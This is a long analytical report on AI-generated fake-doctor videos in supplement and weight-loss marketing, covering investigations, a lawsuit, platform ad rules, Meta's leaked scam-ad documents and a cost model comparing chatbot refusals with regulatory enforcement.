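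Viewers may trust a doctor they recognise before they consider what the doctor is saying, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. That would explain why other accounts selling the same brand imitated the late Michael Mosley, a television doctor. Few TikTok users would have recognised Taylor-Robinson, but his footage was probably useful because it showed him speaking with authority at a professional event.

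The university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that they broke no rules. The professor and his children then also reported them. A couple of days later, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its guidelines, but it only stopped recommending them. It banned the account after Full Fact contacted it on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's email. By then the "thermometer leg" video had more than 365,000 views, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

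Full Fact found apparent deepfakes with links to the same company on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, labelled the videos on one channel as altered or synthetic. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had reported. X had not replied by publication. Full Fact works with Meta on fact-checking and has received money from Google, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate either company's failings.

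Wellness Nest said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. In an earlier statement, it had acknowledged that some affiliates, who earn commission by sharing its links, go too far, and said its small team couldn't monitor them all. Some of the links contained referral codes, the kind companies use to identify whom to pay. Full Fact could not establish whether anyone had been paid through them. It also found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest with deepfakes, including how to choose a person to imitate. The company did not answer questions about the blog.

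eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation*, which relies on a report in the Guardian, credits Full Fact with uncovering hundreds of these videos. Full Fact's own article gives no total. It mentions eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, and "many" on some other accounts.

### How investigators show that a video is generated

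Full Fact's best evidence was the original footage. These deepfakes usually combine a cloned voice with software that redraws the speaker's mouth, but leave the room, clothes and gestures unchanged. An investigator who finds the original can see that the person said something else, and the person can confirm it. The fake itself sometimes contains a clue, as in an apparent deepfake where a Russian economist spoke with both an American and a British accent.

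The doctor in the Gómez video was invented, so there was no original footage to compare it with. Maldita.es instead used Google's Gemini to check the video for SynthID, a watermark that Google's generators add to their output. SynthID is a faint pattern spread through the pictures or sound that people don't notice but Google's software can detect. Gemini found the watermark, which is strong evidence that Google's tools made or edited at least part of the video, because the pattern is very unlikely to appear by accident.

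A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because generators from most other companies don't add Google's mark and heavy editing can damage it. Some generators also attach a signed record of how a file was made, but a recording of the screen won't include it.

Science Feedback ran videos through Hive Moderation, a commercial detector that estimates the likelihood that a clip is AI-generated. The detector generally rated the speech as very likely to be AI-generated, which fits videos that put a cloned voice over a real surgeon's face. Science Feedback didn't report how often the detector is wrong, and how much its errors matter depends on which videos it checks.

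Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 95 percent of AI-generated videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones. If an investigator runs it on 1,000 suspicious videos, 800 of them generated, it flags 760 generated videos and 10 real ones, so nearly 99 percent of its flags are correct. If a platform runs it on 1,000 ordinary health videos, 50 of them generated, it flags about 48 generated videos and 48 real ones, so only about half of its flags are correct. The detector can therefore provide good evidence for a news story but still be too unreliable for automatic removal.

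The most direct proof comes from people who make the videos and explain how they did it.

### Humann v. Ambrosia Brands

In February 2026, Humann, which sells the beetroot supplement SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the rival brand Rosabella. As 404 Media reports, Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos that oversold Rosabella's products. Many featured doctors, and Humann says that all or nearly all of them were AI-generated. It also alleges that some videos were racist. In a June 2025 post, a speaker in surgical scrubs introduces a "doctor" in a white coat, who then praises the products.

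Outside creators made many of the videos. One was Harry Chang, the New Zealander who borrowed another account's script for a liver supplement and explained his method on YouTube. He added a line that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy. He generated a woman in a surgical mask with Google's Veo 3 and a second woman, speaking on a stage, with HeyGen. He used an ElevenLabs voice generator to narrate the script, then combined the clips and audio in an ordinary video editor.

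Chang calls elderly health an extremely profitable niche. He makes his avatars look old because he thinks older viewers find them wise and relatable, and he advises anyone selling to 50-year-olds to make the avatar look 50. His account supports the New York Times' impression that the ad makers choose faces to suit an older audience.

Creators earned commissions on purchases made through the TikTok Shop links on their videos, rather than being paid for views. Luca Washenko, whom 404 Media identifies as Rosabella's founder, said in a promotional video that individual creators had made more than $300,000. He gave Chang a Rolex at a company gathering. Humann alleges that Ambrosia also coached creators through a private channel on the chat service Discord.

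Ambrosia argues in its court filings that Humann has not alleged facts showing that Ambrosia "induced or materially contributed to" what the creators did. This defence is much stronger if Ambrosia only paid commission to strangers who chose their own words than if it told them what to say or its own staff made some of the videos.

The public evidence suggests that Ambrosia was closely involved in the videos but doesn't prove it. The job advertisement for AI video editors mentioned preset scripts, which suggests control over the wording, but it also specified "compliant" content, which Ambrosia could cite in its favour. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. Nobody has shown publicly that the company's own editors made any of the videos in the lawsuit.

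American courts generally require a company suing a competitor for false advertising to prove that a claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can act if the advertiser lacked evidence when it made the claim. Humann would therefore have to prove that beetroot powder doesn't do what a video promised, which could take expensive trials. The fake doctors may help its case, because proving that a doctor doesn't exist is much easier. Humann would still need to show that the deception mattered to buyers and harmed its business. It argues that Rosabella's claims undermine public confidence in other beet products, including its own.

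The case appears to be unresolved as of early December 2026, with no published ruling on Ambrosia's defence. 404 Media found most of the videos named in the suit still on TikTok when it published its article.

### Medvi, where a prescription is needed

Medvi sells weight-loss drugs through telehealth, so its customers need a prescription and a pharmacy to fill it. Regulators can question those licensed prescribers and pharmacies, while a seller of moringa capsules doesn't need to involve either. Medvi's products are also more likely to work, because large trials support the modern weight-loss injections.

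If Techdirt is right that fake doctors and deepfaked photographs drove Medvi's growth, the rules on who may supply a drug did little to keep fake people out of its advertising. Those rules still reduce the harm, because a customer persuaded by a fake photograph should consult a real clinician before getting the drug, while someone who buys a supplement after watching a fake doctor may never consult one.

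Techdirt's article is a critic's account of one company, so it can't show whether telehealth firms use more or fewer fake doctors than supplement firms.

### From a view to a sale or an injury

These investigations don't show what share of supplement marketing uses AI, because nobody counted the videos made without AI. Researchers could estimate the share from a random sample. If AI presenters appeared in 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen supplement videos, the true share would probably be between 8 and 12 percent. Only the platforms could easily draw such a sample, since outsiders have no complete list of posts.

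The published examples are also unusual, because investigators tend to pick videos with millions of views or absurd claims, and they miss fakes that nobody suspects. A few brands recur. Full Fact, the French newspaper 20 Minutes and the British radio station LBC all reported on links to Wellness Nest, while 404 Media and the New York Times both covered Rosabella. Readers could mistake these five reports on two brands for five separate cases.

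Human marketers also set a low standard for comparison. According to Media Matters, sellers in 2021 edited their weight-loss products into strangers' before-and-after videos and used stock photographs of doctors. McEvoy notes that in the study of German influencers' Instagram posts, none of the influencers warned about overdoses or mentioned drug interactions.

In his tutorial, Chang gave a rare figure linking views to money, saying that one video with 1.3 million views made him $67,420. If that was commission at an assumed $6 a jar, people bought about 11,000 jars, or one for every 116 views. If it was total sales at an assumed $30 a jar, they bought about 2,200, or one for every 580 views. Either rate is far above the three sales per 100,000 views assumed earlier for ads on X. But TikTok Shop makes buying easier, and Chang was showing off a successful video to would-be creators he had reason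 to impress.

Evidence of harm is even scarcer. McEvoy mentions a survey of 482 social media users in which those who saw more unverified wellness content also tended to accept more false health beliefs and take more risks with their health. People who already hold such beliefs may seek out that content, so the survey can't show which came first.

The New York Times reported on Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune condition who ordered Rosabella's moringa capsules after seeing Facebook ads for moringa. She took them for months before learning that some were contaminated. According to Marketing Magazine, she had no symptoms of salmonella but says her health worsened while taking the capsules. She doesn't know whether they were the cause and doubts that anyone could prove it.

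Other customers fell ill, and in February 2026 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked the capsules to an outbreak of drug-resistant salmonella. The Star reports that the outbreak led to multiple hospitalisations. Officials can trace such outbreaks because laboratories can match bacteria from a patient with bacteria from a product. The contamination would have made people sick regardless of what the ads claimed.

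## Platform advertising rules and the screening of ads

Facebook, TikTok and YouTube hosted many of the fake doctors that investigators found, although their owners all publish rules against misleading advertising. For supplements, a platform's review is the only routine check on an ad before the public sees it. The rules differ by company, and some are looser than American law.

### Supplement ads

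Meta's *Health and Wellness* policy for ads on Facebook and Instagram lets firms advertise supplements only to adults. It bars claims to cure, heal or eliminate 11 conditions: diabetes, herpes, thyroid disease, psoriasis, Ebola, cancer, autism, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, motor neurone disease and HIV. Meta calls this list exhaustive and exempts claims about treating or managing symptoms.

The list of 11 diseases does not include arthritis, insomnia, depression or heart disease. An ad claiming that turmeric cures arthritis would therefore comply with this rule, although the FDA would clearly consider it a disease claim. The ad could still break the general requirements in Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, which require advertisers to obey local law and avoid deceptive practices. Applying those requirements takes a legal judgment about evidence, whereas a filter can check an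 ad for the 11 listed diseases instantly.

An older version of Meta's policy also barred side-by-side comparisons in ads for weight-loss products, but the current version does not. Sellers can now use AI to generate the "after" photograph in such comparisons. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* policy still prohibits before-and-after comparisons, except in some cases where the advertiser supplies evidence or a clear disclaimer.

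Google's *Healthcare and medicines* comes closer to the FDA's position. Google rejects ads for products without government approval if the marketing implies that they prevent, cure or treat a particular disease. It also rejects ads for any product that has been the subject of a regulatory action or warning, which is stricter than American law. A firm can satisfy the FDA by deleting the offending claim, but Google's wording makes no exception for sellers who have corrected the problem. If Google matched its advertisers against the FDA's public letters, a seller that received a warning letter would also lose its search ads.

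In *Unapproved pharmaceuticals and supplements*, Google also lists banned product names, including "SleepWell (Herbal Xanax)" and "Freedom from Diabetes Kit". The list gives only examples, which is sensible because sellers can quickly rename their products.

TikTok's *Healthcare and Pharmaceuticals* (2025) sets rules country by country. It bans supplement ads in Ukraine but has no entry for supplements in the United States, where only TikTok's general rules apply. Its Australian rules for therapeutic goods, which in Australia include many vitamins and herbal remedies, are much stricter. Advertisers must prove that they have verified the identity of anyone giving a testimonial and that the person has used the product. They must also promise that no testimonial or endorsement comes from a health professional. Testimonials from an AI-generated customer or sleep doctor would not meet these requirements.

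Amazon puts more effort into checking the product. Certified Laboratories' *Amazon Dietary Supplement Requirements for Laboratory Testing* explains that Amazon bars disease claims on supplements and requires outside testing every year. The tests look for contaminants and check the ingredients against the label. Sellers send their documents to an approved testing firm such as Intertek rather than to Amazon. This is another rule stricter than American law, which does not require annual outside tests. The tests could catch a batch of contaminated moringa, but they don't measure whether a capsule improves sleep.

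In its *Worldwide Ad Policies quick reference guide for display ads*, Amazon Ads tells advertisers to be honest, refers those selling health products to a longer set of rules and bans ads for hangover cures. Amazon may suspend or close advertising accounts for severe or repeated breaches, according to its *Sponsored Ads Guidelines and Acceptance Policies*.

### CBD ads and their certifier

Meta, Google and TikTok rely on LegitScript, a private company that vets online sellers for platforms and payment firms. Meta's *Drugs and Pharmaceuticals* policy requires CBD advertisers to have a LegitScript certificate and Meta's written permission. They may advertise only to adults in the United States and may not make health or medical claims. TikTok allows CBD ads only for products used on the skin, limits the audience to people aged 25 or over and requires advertisers to work through one of its sales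 representatives.

Google (2022) likewise accepts ads only for CBD products applied to the skin, and only in California, Colorado and Puerto Rico. The seller must give LegitScript a laboratory analysis and samples to test for THC, then obtain certification from Google as well as LegitScript. A shop in another state may be free to sell a CBD cream but unable to advertise it on Google.

LegitScript's criteria are stricter than Meta's wording. In CBD Oracle's *Q&A Interview Amazon's Hemp Market* (2024), LegitScript said that it did not certify CBD products meant to be swallowed. It also treated any health or structure/function claim as misleading, because the FDA had not approved most CBD products. Under those criteria, a CBD gummy could not qualify for a Meta ad even if its seller made no health claims. Medicare's hemp pilot, by contrast, allows eligible products to carry structure/function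 claims.

LegitScript tells sellers that its certificate will prove their products are tested by a third party, comply with FDA rules and contain no more THC than allowed, but none of this is evidence that a cream relieves pain. Unless Congress acts first, the platforms' THC limit of 0.3 percent will be looser than the new federal definition of hemp that takes effect on 11 December, although advertisers must also follow the law.

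CBD Oracle, a consumer site about cannabis products, reports that Amazon does not let firms sell CBD openly, so many list "hemp" products instead. For *Half of the Hemp Product Listings on Amazon Make Illegal Medical Claims*, the site checked 56 such pages against the FDA's criteria and found disease claims on 52 percent. Almost half of those claims used images suggesting relief from pain or inflammation, which a filter that reads only text would miss. Even if the 56 pages were a random sample, the true share could range from about 39 to 65 percent. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with effective screening.

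| Company | Supplements in the US | CBD in the US | AI-made ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Adults only; no claim to cure 11 listed diseases | LegitScript certificate and Meta's permission; no health claims | Automatic label, usually inside a menu |
| Google | No disease claims for unapproved products; no products under a regulatory warning | Skin products in three places; certificates from LegitScript and Google | Label setting for advertisers |
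| TikTok | General rules only | Skin products; LegitScript certificate; audience aged 25 or over | Label required on realistic content |
| Amazon | No disease claims; yearly product tests | No open sale | No specific rule in its short display-ad guide |
| OpenAI, in ChatGPT | Approved firms, case by case | Skin products without THC may qualify | No false endorsements |

### Labels on AI-made ads

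Meta (2025) announced that it would add an "AI info" label to ads when it detected that the advertiser had used another company's AI tools. It had already begun labelling ads made with its own tools. Detection depends on industry-standard signals in the file, so it can miss files without them. According to Meta's help page, the label normally appears behind the three-dot menu and only sometimes beside the word "Sponsored". When it is in the menu, a viewer would have to be suspicious already to find it. In experiments, even prominent warnings did little to reduce the influence of deepfakes, so a label inside a menu probably does less.

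Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose certain realistic AI content, and Meta rejects an ad if it finds that the advertiser has not done so. Meta's health policy has no equivalent requirement, so it does not oblige an advertiser to disclose that a cardiologist in an ad is AI-generated.

TikTok has required a label on realistic AI-generated ads since 21 July 2026, with penalties up to a permanent ban, according to the marketing agency Stellar Search's *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026). Google introduced a label setting the same month. PPC Land's *Advertisers face mandatory AI ad labels across Google's five platforms* describes the labels as mandatory, but Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) presents the setting as help for advertisers complying with laws in the European Union, India and New York.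 New York's law requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The penalty for a first violation is $1,000, about what a seller would pay for a few videos with human creators.

### Ads inside a chatbot

OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, lists supplements among the health products that approved American advertisers may promote, case by case. The policy generally prohibits health ads outside the United States. Search Engine Journal reported that the August version already included supplements.

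OpenAI bars ads for supplements "marketed with unsupported health claims outside major retail channels". It may allow ads without medical claims for supplements that major retailers sell widely. A reviewer can easily check whether a large retailer stocks a product, but this doesn't reliably show whether the product's health claims are supported. Big American pharmacy chains have long sold Prevagen, whose memory claims a jury found unsupported. OpenAI's general ban on unfounded claims also applies to supplements sold by major retailers.

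The placement rules have no obvious equivalent in older media. OpenAI does not show ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own diabetes should therefore not see an ad for a blood-sugar capsule beside the answer. Ads may still appear when a user mentions an illness only in passing.

OpenAI also offers tools that write ads. Its *Ad tools terms* do not guarantee that the ads they produce will comply with the law, and they forbid advertisers to use the tools for illegal ads or unauthorised imitations of real people. OpenAI can therefore write, review and show the same ad, while the seller remains responsible for having evidence for its claims.

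### How an ad passes review

Suppose the owner of the sleep-gummy firm submits the video of a fake doctor to Meta as an ad. Automated tools check the images, text, targeting and the page the ad links to, usually within 24 hours. Meta can review the ad again after it starts running, and users can report it. If Meta rejects the ad, the owner can edit it and submit it as a new one. The owner can learn which words the system accepts by making changes such as replacing "cures insomnia" with "for people who can't sleep", and a chatbot makes each attempt nearly free.

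Platforms also verify advertisers to find out who is paying for an ad. Meta may require extra checks from advertisers who behave suspiciously or sell in categories that attract scammers. OpenAI assesses every advertiser who signs up on its ads manager. It also requires advertisers to have a website that clearly identifies the business, and it does not let ads link directly to messaging chats. A regulator with access to verified names would know whom to contact about an ad, although a verified firm can still make a false claim.

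OpenAI uses language models and other software to review each ad and its landing page, and refers some decisions to human reviewers. It does not run ads that its systems cannot evaluate. A language model may recognise a disease claim in a picture or a paraphrase that a list of banned words would miss. But it cannot determine whether the seller has a trial to support the claim, and neither can a model asked to write the ad.

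Account bans also vary. If Meta restricts one person on a shared business account, the other members may still be able to advertise. Google suspends unauthorised pharmacies without warning as soon as it detects them, but its health policy does not apply that penalty to disease claims for supplements.

Outsiders have limited means of checking how well platforms screen ads. Meta's Ad Library shows all the ads currently running and keeps political ads for seven years, but an American supplement ad generally disappears when its campaign ends. Researchers therefore cannot easily count how many ads featured fake doctors last year.

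### Posts that avoid ad review

Meta's age limit on supplement ads and its certificate for CBD are rules for paid ads. In 2019 a Facebook spokesperson confirmed that unpaid posts about hemp and CBD did not break the site's Community Standards, according to The Verge Today. Meta may have changed its position on unpaid posts since. An account with a million followers can reach a large audience without submitting an ad.

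Affiliate videos like those for Rosabella avoid ad review in a similar way, since the brand pays commission instead of buying an ad. The FTC treats such videos as advertising because the creator has a financial stake in the sale. TikTok moderates these posts, but creators don't have to submit them for ad review first.

TikTok also has rules for branded content, which creators post in return for payment or another benefit. Its *Branded content policy country specific requirements* states that content prohibited in branded posts may still be allowed in paid ads, so the written rules for creators can be stricter. But compliance is hard to check, because a brand with 300 affiliates has 300 people uploading videos from their own accounts.

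### Meta's internal documents

On 6 November 2025, Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes it with later articles. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the Gulf Times reprint of the article.

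In late 2024 Meta staff projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. The $16 billion covers illegal gambling, fake shops and investment fraud as well as banned medical products. Meta counted dubious health products among its violating ads, but Reuters gives no separate figure for them, so these estimates can't be used to calculate how much Meta earns from false supplement claims.

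The documents are better evidence of how Meta enforced its rules. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95 percent certainty. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. A small advertiser could collect eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million.

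Some of the failures came from the rules themselves. Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An ad for an arthritis cure could get past Meta's list of 11 diseases in the same way.

Meta staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion unpaid, or "organic," scam attempts a day, in addition to the 15 billion ads. Reuters gives the example of people promoting phony cures in cancer-treatment groups.

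Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15 percent figure was not a hard limit, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

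Those removals cannot be compared directly with the 15 billion, because the removals are a count of ads and the 15 billion is a count of times users saw them. In a statement to Platformer for *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta said fraud made up less than 10 percent of its revenue. Platformer notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024 and that no platform publishes how common scams are. A platform with more scams can remove more of them, so removal counts do not show which company screens better.

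Reuters' second investigation, in December 2025, shows more directly that enforcement effort matters. Meta had estimated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Other changes could have contributed to the rise, including Meta's decision to admit new Chinese ad agencies again. The victims included shoppers in Taiwan who had bought bogus health supplements. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

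Charging suspect advertisers more could work if the increase is large enough. The gummy seller with AI-made videos makes $350 on each account. If Meta raised the price of ad space by 50 percent, $500 of ad spending would buy two thirds as many views and income would fall from $1,000 to about $667, leaving $17 after the cost of the ads and videos. A 54 percent increase would remove the profit. Meta would still collect the $500, and honest firms under suspicion would also pay the higher price. Stone said that tests of the real policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

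### A million ads and a filter

Even a good filter makes many mistakes if most ads follow the rules. If a platform reviews one million ads and 2 percent break its rules, there are 20,000 bad ads and 980,000 acceptable ones. The table shows how the same filter might perform at four hypothetical settings, from the one that flags the most ads to the one that flags the fewest.

| Share of bad ads caught | Share of good ads flagged | Bad ads caught | Good ads flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Bad ads missed |
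|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 19,600 | 98,000 | 17% | 400 |
| 90% | 3% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 38% | 2,000 |
| 60% | 0.3% | 12,000 | 2,940 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 30% | 0.03% | 6,000 | 294 | 95% | 14,000 |

At the 90 percent setting, more than six in ten flags are wrong, although the filter flags only 3 percent of the good ads. Raising the threshold fixes this but lets most bad ads through. The last row is closest to Meta's reported rule, which was even stricter because it required 95 percent certainty about each banned advertiser, not just on average.

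A threshold for banning advertisers also implies a judgment about how much harm each kind of mistake does. If *p* is the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, a ban is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of leaving a fraudster active exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of banning an honest firm. A 95 percent threshold therefore implies that banning an honest firm does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster active, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. A 50 percent threshold implies that the two mistakes are equally harmful.

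A high threshold for closing an account is defensible because a ban can ruin a small firm. Using the same threshold for every response except raising the advertiser's price is harder to defend. A platform could have people review the uncertain cases. At the 90 percent setting, reviewers spending two minutes on each of the 47,400 flagged ads would need 1,580 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost $47,400, or less than five cents per ad submitted.

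Reviewers could decide the obvious cases, such as ads that promise a cancer cure or feature a doctor who does not exist. For milder claims, the platform would still have to ask the seller for evidence.

Screening by product would also help. If 30 percent of 100,000 supplement ads broke the rules, the filter in the second row would catch 27,000 of them and wrongly flag 2,100 others, so 93 percent of its flags would be correct. The Canadian survey, which found medical claims for more than half of CBD products, suggests that a rate this high is possible.

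Easily produced variants of an ad weaken any of these settings. If each version of a bad ad has a 10 percent chance of passing and the seller submits 20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Closing the account after eight rejections would lower that to 57 percent. These figures treat each version as an independent attempt, which overstates the seller's chances if the filter recognises the shared claim.

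### Responses to the leak

In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate Meta's income from scam ads. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued the company in December. Reuters also reported that month that Meta staff had warned internally in 2024 that the company needed to invest more to reduce growing harm.

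American law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, including advertisers. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), however, a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue a claim that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against scam ads. Publishing an advertising rule may therefore expose a platform to a lawsuit it would not otherwise face.

The British consumer group Which? wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to introduce codes on fraudulent advertising as soon as possible, Cavaglieri reports in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*. European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 to make platforms liable to payment providers in some cases where the platforms fail to remove fraudulent content after a warning. That agreement targets payment fraud, so it may not help a customer who receives the capsules they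 ordered, even if the capsules are useless.

Meta's internal plan was to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited ads to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Six percent of its 2024 revenue would be almost $10 billion.

### Regulators that scan ads themselves

Public and self-regulatory bodies have begun to look for ads that break the rules without waiting for complaints. The most developed system is Active Ad Monitoring, run by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded body that applies Britain's advertising codes. It collects online ads, uses machine learning to pick out likely breaches and passes them to specialists.

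According to the ASA's annual report for 2024, the system processed 28 million ads that year. Advertisers changed or withdrew nearly 34,000 ads after the ASA intervened. About 94 percent of those came from proactive work with the system, or roughly one for every 900 ads scanned. The share of ads that broke the rules may be higher, since the ASA concentrates on chosen topics and does not pursue every possible breach. The total also covers all kinds of products, so it can't be used to work out a success rate for health ads.

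In July 2025 the ASA ruled against a group of ads for prescription weight-loss drugs that the system had helped to identify. British law bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, so the name of the drug can be enough to establish a breach, which makes these cases well suited to software. Software can also check many supplement claims more easily in Britain than in the United States, because Britain kept the European system of authorised health claims.

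The FDA's September 2025 announcement that it would use AI to find misleading drug advertising gave no error rates. The agency could use the same software to find disease claims in supplement ads. It could choose a more sensitive setting than a platform that bans accounts automatically, because an official can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes with no effect on the seller. Enforcement would still be limited by the number of letters staff can send. If the software found 10,000 supplement sellers making disease claims and staff sent 100 letters a year, 99 percent of those sellers would get no letter that year.

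## Refusals and downstream enforcement compared

An AI company can train a model to refuse requests from any number of sellers, but it cannot see most sellers' evidence. Regulators can demand that evidence from only a few sellers a year. A simple model of one seller's decision shows how much refusals and enforcement can each achieve.

### A seller's decision

A seller who cares only about money will run an unsupported claim if

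π > c + pF

Here π is the seller's expected profit from a campaign after paying for stock, postage and ad space, but before paying to make the ad. The cost of making the ad is c, p is the probability that enforcers catch the seller, and F is what the seller then loses in fines, refunds and legal bills.

Refusals raise c. But the seller will choose the cheapest method that works, so

c = min(c₁, c₂, …, c₆, cₒ, cₕ)

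where c₁ to c₆ are the costs of making the ad with six online AI tools, cₒ is the cost with an open-weight model and cₕ is the cost with human writers and performers. When a tool refuses, its cost drops out of the list. The seller then pays only the difference between that tool and the next cheapest method.

Enforcement raises a seller's expected penalty, pF, where p is the chance that enforcers act against the seller in a given year and F is the penalty. If enforcers can act against K sellers a year and choose them at random from the N who break the law, then p = K/N. When N grows and K doesn't, p falls for every seller who breaks the law.

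Suppose that before generative AI, 1,000 sellers broke the law, and enforcers could act against 50 a year, each of whom lost $20,000. At the earlier estimates of $300 for a human-made video and $30 for an AI-made one, a five-video campaign cost $1,500 then and costs $150 now. Suppose also that cheaper videos have increased the number of these sellers fivefold, while the enforcers have the same staff.

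To add refusals, assume that 40 percent of sellers are careless and give up when a tool refuses. The other 60 percent are determined and try another tool, losing $10 worth of time at each refusal. Each seller is equally likely to start with any of the six tools. If all six refuse, the determined sellers hear about it, skip them and pay an extra $100 to set up an open-weight model.

| Situation | Sellers (N) | Cost of the ads (c) | Chance of a penalty (p) | Expected penalty (pF) | Profit needed to go ahead |
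|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 1,000 | $1,500 | 5% | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| AI tools, five times as many sellers | 5,000 | $150 | 1% | $200 | $350 |
| Two of the six tools refuse | 4,333 | $154 | 1.15% | $231 | $385 |
| All six refuse, open-weight models don't | 3,000 | $250 | 1.67% | $333 | $583 |
| Every model refuses, open-weight included | 3,000 | $1,500 | 1.67% | $333 | $1,833 |
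| No refusals, five times the enforcement | 5,000 | $150 | 5% | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| All six refuse, five times the enforcement | 3,000 | $250 | 8.33% | $1,667 | $1,917 |

Cheaper videos account for $1,350 of the fall from $2,500 to $350, and thinner enforcement accounts for the other $800. Two of the six tools passed Modi's audit, and refusals at two tools recover only $35. Most of that comes from careless sellers dropping out, which leaves enforcers with fewer targets. Refusals cost a determined seller an extra $4 on average.

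The sleep-gummy seller who earns $500 on each account before paying for videos would not have started at the old prices. With AI tools the seller goes ahead, even when two of them refuse. Refusals by all six tools would narrowly stop the campaign. But if one person set up an open-weight model and sold access to ten sellers for $10 each, the profit needed would fall to $493, below the seller's $500, and the campaign would resume.

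The table simplifies each seller's choices. Sellers who drop out because the campaign is no longer profitable would also raise p for the rest, so the bottom rows understate the effect. The combined row shows that the two measures reinforce each other, because refusals leave enforcers with fewer sellers to search.

### The case for refusals

A business owner who has never heard of the FTC's evidence rule may ask a chatbot for ten posts saying that turmeric cures arthritis. If the model declines and explains why, the owner learns about the rule before any customer sees the claim, and no regulator has to find the firm. The developer can also handle five times as many such requests without hiring anyone, while an enforcement agency can't.

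The size of this benefit depends on how many sellers are careless, which nobody appears to have measured. Shover and Humphreys found that half of the CBD firms that received an ordinary FDA letter had removed their claims or added a disclaimer, which suggests that many sellers will change their copy when someone objects. But a regulator's letter is more frightening than a chatbot's refusal. Developers could learn more by counting how many accounts rephrase a refused cure claim, how many accept a milder version and how many leave.

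The effect of refusals also depends on market share. If all six tools in the example had equal shares, refusals at two of them would stop 667 of the 2,000 careless sellers. If those two had 70 percent of the users, refusals would stop 1,400. A refusal policy at the most popular chatbot could therefore stop more careless sellers than the same policy at three small ones.

Refusals are least effective against the most harmful sellers. Harry Chang made his liver-supplement video with tools from three companies. A shot of a woman in a surgical mask or on a stage would not look suspicious on its own, and none of the companies necessarily had the whole ad in its system.

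Open-weight models make this worse. A developer can train one to refuse, but people who download it can train the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the copies. No company or government could therefore now bring about the outcome in the row where every model refuses.

Refusals may also push some sellers towards less careful models. If a model refuses to write "cures arthritis", the seller may switch to one that writes the claim and adds an invented trial, when the first model might have suggested "supports healthy joints" instead.

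### The case for enforcement

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, to order a firm to hand over its studies. This lets it distinguish between the two magnesium sellers who send a chatbot the same request, because only one of them has a good trial to produce. An honest firm may still pay a large legal bill, but it can show its evidence before anyone forbids the claim.

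Enforcement also covers ads however they are made, because the seller's liability does not depend on who or what wrote the claim. The FTC's legal test would not need to change if open-weight models became as good as the best commercial ones.

Its weakness is p. Rearranging the model gives the penalty that would deter a seller:

F > (π − c)/p

To deter the gummy seller, who has $500 of profit and $150 of video costs, the penalty must exceed $7,000 if the chance of a case is 5 percent and $35,000 if it is 1 percent. Such a fine would not deter a seller who has no savings or no traceable address. An FDA warning letter carries no fine, so the recipient may lose only the sales that the deleted claim would have made.

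Suppose a seller using throwaway accounts would lose only $500 if caught. Five times as much enforcement would raise the expected penalty from $5 to $25. Refusals at all six tools would add about $100 to the seller's costs, four or five times as much, but would not stop a campaign that earns $500. Larger penalties work on established brands, which have money and a reputation to lose.

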